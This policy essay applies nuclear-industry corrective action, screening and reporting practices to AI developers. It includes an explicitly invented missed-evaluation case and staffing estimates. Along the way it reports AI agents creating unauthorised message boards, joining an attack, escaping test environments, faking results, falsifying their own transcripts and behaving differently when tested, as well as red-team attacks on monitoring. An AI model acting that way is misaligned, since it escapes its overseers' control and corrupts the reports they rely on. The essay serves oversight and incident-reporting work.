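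According to one footnote, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. It isn't clear whether the researchers knew this in May or learned it while investigating in July. If they knew in May, more people inside the company had warning than OpenAI's account of a single team suggests.

METR wants such investigations to become routine. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It proposes that companies track such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

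For now, an investigator depends on the company's invitation. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says it also worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The consultants at Millstone took payment from the company they watched, but a federal order had put them there, and the company couldn't end their work by declining to invite them back.

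## Nuclear practices tested for use in AI development

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet explain why no action followed what its staff saw in May 2026. Nuclear plants have procedures that are meant to keep warnings from being lost in this way, but those procedures failed at Davis-Besse, Millstone and Watts Bar, each time at a different point in the process.

### Where the warnings got stuck

| Case | Did a record exist? | What stopped it | What forced action |
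|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Yes, for ten years | Wrong explanations and early closure | An inspection the NRC had pressed for |
| Millstone | Yes, from engineers who argued openly | Managers who resisted and retaliated | A petition, press coverage and closed reactors |
| Watts Bar | In surveys and complaints | Fear, and managers who softened the diagnosis | Complaints to the NRC and the inspector general |
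| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Staff saw the behaviour in May; no report is public | The people who approved the restart didn't know what colleagues knew | An alert about a later attack |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | In transcripts | Nobody read them | OpenAI's announcement |

Engineers at Davis-Besse reported many problems, so a better reporting form would have changed little there. At Watts Bar, operators were afraid to write down their concerns, so even the best screening committee couldn't have graded them. Anthropic needed someone to read reports more than it needed someone to file them. A developer that copies the most visible part of the nuclear system, probably the hotline, may be improving something that already worked.

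All five cases are failures. A report that led to a quick repair leaves no public record, so the comparison can show which parts fail but not how often.

### One report system open to everyone

A laboratory's version of the condition report would be one short form that researchers, contractors and security staff could all use to report a missed evaluation, a monitor that someone switched off, or an agent in a place it shouldn't be. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes something similar for organisations that deploy AI, with "low-friction" channels for reporting incidents and near misses and protected routes for escalating them.

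The main benefit would have been a searchable record. If the OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May had filed a two-line report about it, the people who responded on 5 July could have found that report before the restart.

A corrective action program depends on people using it. AI staff already have bug trackers, incident channels and chat, and a researcher who has told a colleague about a problem in chat will feel that she has reported it. The company would have to let her turn a chat message into a report in a few seconds. It would also have to avoid assigning repairs to the people who report faults, a practice that kept some people at Davis-Besse from reporting at all. Ranking teams by how many reports they file would ruin the system fastest, because teams would stop filing them.

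### Daily screening by people outside the team

A plant's screening committee is only partly independent because its members all want the plant to run, and staff at the Davis-Besse plant graded some significant problems as routine.

A laboratory could do slightly better with a committee of five people from security, evaluations, infrastructure, research and legal compliance, and a rule that nobody grades a report about their own team. The committee would have asked why a hacking test was still running after the alert of 27 June. But a committee that meets on weekday mornings is too slow, because 27 June was a Saturday and agents reached the internet within a day of the July restart. Somebody on call must therefore be able to stop a run at any hour.

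It is hard to tell from public documents who at an AI company is responsible for incident reporting, or for pausing or restricting a model. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published frameworks, laws and other sources to describe a generic AI company, and found nobody named as responsible for any of these. They found an authority that could widen a model's deployment, but none that could narrow it. Companies may well have assigned these responsibilities without saying so publicly.

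The committee needs members senior enough to give a high grade even when a research director objects. Without them, it will drift towards low grades, because every high grade takes several good engineers away from their work for weeks.

### Causes and extent in grave cases

The nuclear record shows how easily a cause evaluation can go wrong. TVA chose its remedies first, and FENOC's staff started from their conclusions.

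AI developers can search for other instances of a problem faster than nuclear plants can. Anthropic searched its hacking tests in about a day, while an engineer could not look inside every valve in a plant in that time. Anthropic then ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own test environment, but it did find various faulty settings that models had used, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. This was effectively an extent-of-condition check, and Anthropic has encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

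The transcripts don't show organisational causes. Finding them depends on investigators who can interview managers and record that a deadline or a budget contributed. A laboratory would be blaming the mechanic if it concluded that the model was too persistent and trained it further, but did nothing about whoever connected the test to the internet.

### Independent checks that fixes worked

The auditors at Davis-Besse were formally independent, but they praised the cleaning of a reactor vessel head without ever having looked at it. A checker at an AI laboratory should therefore try to reproduce the failure. METR and Redwood staff did this when they attacked OpenAI's monitoring in October, and they found holes that replaying old records had not shown.

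Outside review of a company's safety claims also has precedents. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of harmful autonomous action by Anthropic's models to be very low. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. The reviewers assessed an argument about risk rather than a repair, but publishing a critic's view alongside the company's own is useful in both cases.

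*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them and at behaving accordingly. Nuclear equipment doesn't present this difficulty, because a valve leaks whether or not an inspector is watching. If a lab fixes a problem by training the model to behave, a good test result could mean that the model has learned what tests look like. Fixes outside the model, such as a network with no route to the internet, are easier to check.

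### A confidential channel outside the line

Employee concerns programs have a mixed record in the nuclear industry. Having a working program was one of the tests Millstone had to pass. At Watts Bar, program staff rewrote the findings of their own outside investigators. At Davis-Besse, the ombudsman had no file on the most important concern.

California already requires large AI developers to have an anonymous channel for raising concerns. The nuclear practice would add a link from that channel to the report system, so that the technical part of each concern becomes an ordinary report the same day, as it does at a plant.

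Employees who report concerns will be harder to keep anonymous at an AI company than at a nuclear plant. Perhaps six people know how a particular evaluation was run, and the company logs nearly everything they type. The post *AIs as Whistleblowers* points out that AI research agents can read file systems and staff messages. An employee may reasonably doubt that a form on the company's network is anonymous, so an outside firm should run the reporting channel and report to the board. The channel will fail if staff come to see it as an arm of the legal department, and one careless question to the wrong manager could be enough to cause this.

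### Regular measurement of willingness to speak

The 2013 survey at Watts Bar showed the decline three years before the NRC's letter, and TVA responded by changing the firm that did the survey.

AI developers have hardly begun to adopt such practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. In its framework, xAI mentions possibly surveying employees about future developments in AI, but not about whether they feel able to raise objections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors judge whether a company's culture encourages people to look for hidden faults before they cause incidents. Auditors would need some evidence of what staff feel able to say.

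AI companies could reasonably start by having an outside firm survey staff twice a year. The firm would ask the same questions each time, report results for every department large enough to protect respondents' anonymity, and count the people who refused to answer. Comparing results over time may be difficult at companies that reorganise every few months. The results are also harder to interpret when staff own shares worth millions, because they can feel free to speak and still prefer not to damage the share price. Managers can also put pressure on respondents, as at Watts Bar, so companies should compare the survey results with the number of complaints to the authorities.

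### An outside body with access and powers

The NRC missed the hole at Davis-Besse even though it had access to the relevant report. But at Millstone and Watts Bar, managers changed course only after the NRC intervened, and they were more worried by the prospect of a fine or a closed reactor than by their own employees.

An AI equivalent of the nuclear regulator would need the right to read any report in a company's corrective action system, talk to staff alone, and penalise retaliation. At present these powers are split among different bodies or held by none. METR reads internal records when a company invites it, and the state officials who can punish retaliation don't routinely read records. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) sets out what companies should tell regulators and auditors about the models they use internally. A regulator could learn from such reports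 which safeguards a company believes it has, and from the company's condition reports how often those safeguards failed.

AI inspectors who are independent of the industry would be hard to find. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a Japanese regulator that sat inside the ministry promoting nuclear power, depended on the industry's engineers to write its rules, and exchanged staff with the companies. The operator, TEPCO, was formally committed to safety culture, but it admitted to falsifying reports in 29 cases. Very few people understand how a frontier model is trained, and most of them have worked for a developer or would like to, so an AI inspectorate would face the same pressure from the start to rely on the companies it inspects.

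The council observes that operators disclose small problems more willingly when they expect the regulator to treat them fairly, so severity is not the solution.

### A missed evaluation, from report to review

The company, people and figures in this example are invented. A developer starts an 80-day training run on 22 March 2026. Its written procedure requires evaluators to test a saved copy of the model for hacking ability within 24 hours of completing each quarter of the planned computing. The evaluators run the first test on 11 April and find nothing alarming. The second test is due on 1 May, when the run is half finished.

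On Tuesday 5 May an engineer looking for those results finds none. The run is about 55% complete. She spends four minutes writing a report that identifies the run, the saved copy, the rule and the missing file. She doesn't say whose fault it is.

The safety lead on call has to decide at once whether the run can continue. He pauses it at 11:40 and has evaluators test the halfway copy and the latest one. Both score below the company's threshold, and the run resumes at 18:40 on Wednesday, after 31 hours. If the run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and the company finds no other work for them, the pause costs $3.1 million.

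The screening committee meets on Wednesday morning and chooses grade A without waiting for the results, because the failure is that the company trained a model for four days without knowing what it could do. The head of training becomes the owner. Two investigators from other departments have until 27 May to find the cause.

They find it in the software that starts the evaluations, which schedules them by counting training steps. The planned run had 800,000 steps, so the halfway test was set for step 400,000. On 11 April, just after the first test, the training team doubled the amount of data in each step. Each step then used twice as much computing, so the run reached its halfway point at step 300,000. The software would have started the halfway test at the three-quarter mark, on 21 May.

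That explains the software. The investigators also learn that no one was required to tell the evaluators about the change. A warning light on a shared status page had been amber since Saturday, and three people had seen it, but each assumed the test was queued.

To determine the extent of condition, the investigators check the 23 other runs that have used the software since January. Six had changed their step size. Four of those were tested late, and two ended before they were tested. One of the two untested models has been writing code inside the company for a month. Evaluators test it the same afternoon and find that it too is below the threshold. The investigators then look for other safety checks that count steps and find one, the job that saves copies for security review.

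The head of training closes the report on 26 June with this evidence:

- the signed results for both copies of the model and for the two models that had missed their tests;
- the list of 23 runs, with the numbers of the new reports that came out of it;
- a record of a small trial run in which engineers changed the step size and the software still stopped at the right point;
- the new rule that only an evaluator can release a run from such a stop, and that anyone who changes a training setting must list the safety checks that depend on it.

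An auditor from another department rejects the first version of this file because it contains the corrected code but no evidence that the training cluster is using it.

At the end of September the auditor reviews the eleven runs since then. All 33 evaluations happened on time, but in five of them the evaluators gave the model two attempts at each task instead of the usual ten, because a cluster was sitting idle until they finished. The fix had put the tests on schedule but made some of them worse, so she opens a new report.

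### Reports and hours in a week

If the company has 2,000 staff in research, engineering and security, and each writes one report every ten weeks, it would have to handle 200 reports a week, or 40 per working day. The National Research Council says that a US nuclear plant can log over 100 problems daily, many of them minor.

| Work | Assumption | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Five people, two minutes per report | 33 |
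| Grade A | One every two weeks, 150 hours each | 75 |
| Grade B | Ten, 15 hours each | 150 |
| Grade C | Sixty, one hour each | 60 |
| Grade D | About 130, ten minutes each | 22 |
| Checks before closure | Eight hours for grade A, two for grade B | 24 |
| Later reviews | Twenty hours for each grade A report | 10 |
| Total | | 374 |

At 35 hours a week, this is the work of about eleven people, or roughly 0.5% of the staff. The estimate excludes the repairs themselves. Experienced engineers have to do the work for grades A and B, and the company would rather use them elsewhere.

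The reporting rate is the weakest assumption. If staff wrote five times as many reports and all the extra ones were grade D, the total would rise to about 640 hours, or 18 people. If the extra reports were as serious as the rest, the work would take 53 people, but the problems being reported would then matter more than the work of processing them. The company could therefore handle a large increase in trivial reports, provided the committee spends only two minutes on each.

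### Agents as reporters and as subjects

These figures cover reports by people, who do a shrinking share of the work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50.

If every flag became a condition report, screening alone would take almost 17,000 hours a week, the work of some 480 people. So software has to merge and filter the flags first, and it may discard serious ones. Reviewers can't estimate how many from the 50 flags they read, because the filter chose those, but they could from a random sample of the discarded flags. If they read 300 of these and found nothing serious, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were serious. With 100,000 flags a week, that could still mean almost 1,000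 serious ones. To lower the limit to 100, they would have to read 3,000 flags without finding a serious one, which at ten minutes each would occupy 14 people. A large developer could afford to employ them.

AI agents could also write reports. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that as agents take over research, employees will lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice misconduct, so companies should train agents to report it, including violations of their safety frameworks. In one of its examples, an agent sees that someone has changed a safety evaluation to skip three tests. It looks up the history and finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, so it does not file a report.

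The example suits accusations, where a false alarm can hurt someone. A condition report doesn't accuse anyone, so an agent could file two lines about a missing result or a broken monitor without investigating first. These reports could go into a separate queue sorted by software. About 500 of the agents on the Hugging Face message board didn't join the attack. It is unknown whether any of them would have used a reporting channel, but offering one would have taken little effort.

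Letting agents secretly report on employees is riskier. The post proposes giving agents private workspaces and sometimes hiding their reasoning from the user they are investigating, but acknowledges that this could let a misaligned agent scheme. It also says false reports could overwhelm reviewers. Ordinary open reports give the company much of the benefit without either problem.

So agents should both file reports and be the subject of them, but not on the same terms as people. An agent's report is closer to an instrument reading than to testimony, and someone should check it before acting on it. Since agents falsified some of their own transcripts in July, no model should grade or close a report about itself or a closely related model. Every report should have a human owner, because the board can't hold an agent accountable for a missed due date.

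### Who has proposed nuclear models, and who doubts them

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Much of this literature is about weapons, treaties and international agencies. Work on domestic safety regulation is newer, and Hatz calls it "quite optimistic". This newer work includes Ortega's proposal that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents.

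Hatz collects the usual criticisms, which are that AI is a general-purpose technology, software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, people disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly. Several of these are much stronger against an arms treaty than against a report system. Inspectors can count warheads more easily than copies of a program, but a company doesn't need to count anything to find out why its own staff skipped a test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also disputes the criticism about detection, because training a frontier model takes huge, visible infrastructure that only a handful of companies can afford.

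Two recent articles recommend the nuclear industry's own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a model for AI companies. US nuclear companies founded it after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, writes in the L.A. Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that experts from each company inspect the others' plants. He thinks the outside evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive wants to place inside AI companies would do a similar job but lack the necessary independence. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, also supports the model in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, but warns that an industry body could turn into a cartel or a public relations exercise, and that private coordination works only inside a system of public authority.

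Others look to the wider research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with few accidents. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares its proposed research norms with the "preoccupation with failure" that researchers have found in nuclear plants and air traffic control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also draws on this research but warns against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to assess the safety of nuclear plants, told MIT Technology Review in *To avoid AI doom, learn from nuclear safety* (2023) that AI developers would learn more from a different nuclear model, the long history of safety research on nuclear weapons.

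The most detailed recent plan for incident reporting comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia and Cisco. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* presents the plan as a draft for public comment. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report unauthorised access by AI systems to other people's computers, along with certain near misses, and would preserve the prompts, logs and credentials involved. They would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send a confidential report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe the repair within 90 days. Incidents would be reportable regardless of intent, even if the target was believed to be a simulation, so Anthropic's misconfigured tests would have qualified.

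This would give companies a way to learn from each other's incidents, which they now lack. However, it covers only security, so the missed evaluation in the example above would fall outside it unless an agent had also broken into something. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats near misses and the choice between mandatory and voluntary reporting as separate design questions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses a country's official reporting rules partly by whether they cover near misses.

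### Few settled procedures, and research that changes weekly

Nuclear plants have thousands of written procedures, while many AI safety commitments are too vague to violate. This is a good reason for AI laboratories to start small. Most developers could list about twenty steps that they expect people to follow, such as running certain tests before release, keeping hacking tests off the internet and leaving monitors on. A report about something that no rule covers is also useful because it shows where a rule is missing.

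Research does move on before anyone has written a procedure, as the same sceptic will add, but the safety steps change more slowly, and in the invented case the change itself caused the failure. The danger is that outdated rules stay in force, people break them daily for good reasons, and they stop noticing which ones matter. A laboratory can avoid this by amending rules quickly, with each amendment approved within a day or two by someone outside the team that wants it and the reason kept on file.

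### No licence, and lawyers who prefer silence

The objection that the system isn't backed by a licence is largely right. The NRC can be lenient about a minor violation because it has the power to punish it harshly, and it can keep a reactor shut until the workplace improves. Victor thinks the US government can no longer credibly threaten AI companies. California's penalties and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a start, but a $1 million penalty is less than the hypothetical company lost in half a day of paused training.

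Without a licence, a company can still run the reporting system, the screening, the investigations and the checks on repairs, and it has reason to, because they also catch expensive mistakes. The confidential channel and the surveys depend more on managers' goodwill. The outside body can't exist in any serious form until a law creates it or the companies bind themselves to its oversight.

Company lawyers also have reason to worry about condition reports. A report of a missed evaluation may amount to a written admission that the company broke its framework, and breaking it now violates California law. TVA's lawyers probably had a similar worry about the word "chilled".

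A company that avoids writing a report still leaves evidence, though. The logs, the chat messages and the amber warning light would all come out in a lawsuit, and they would show that people knew and did nothing. A report followed by a prompt repair would look better, and the law could help by rewarding companies for doing this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that aviation reporting systems offer confidentiality and limited immunity from enforcement, and *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal to separate incident reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act. The Open Secure AI Alliance says its plan follows NASA's aviation system, but the plan offers companies no such protection. A state attorney general could copy the NRC's non-cited violation and treat breaches more leniently when a company has recorded and corrected them.

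### Ritual, delay and cost

Reporting can become a ritual, as it did at Davis-Besse, where the staff responsible for reports closed one after another by citing leaking flanges. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research on Japan before Fukushima that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance. AI companies may be more prone to this than nuclear plants, because one language model can write a convincing cause evaluation in seconds and another can approve it.

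No procedure fully prevents that. The most useful defence is probably a crude monthly check. Someone who had nothing to do with the work picks ten closed reports at random and checks the actual network setting or test result before reading the explanation. If three of the ten repairs are not in place, the company should tell the board that before reporting how many reports it closed on time.

The last complaint, that AI developers would import the delays and expense of nuclear regulation along with its safety, applies less to the corrective action program. Much of the delay comes from licensing, where a company has to wait for approval, whereas the corrective action program mostly runs inside the company and after the fact. Eleven reviewers would also cost little for an organisation that spends millions on a day of training.

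The main drawback of these practices is the time lost to pauses, which will seem worse as agents do more. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Every hold point adds to that wait, and a competitor that removes its hold points will train faster until something goes wrong. The nuclear companies set up INPO because the accident at Three Mile Island had damaged all of them. AI developers haven't had a comparable accident, and Victor doubts that the incidents so far are enough to make them act.
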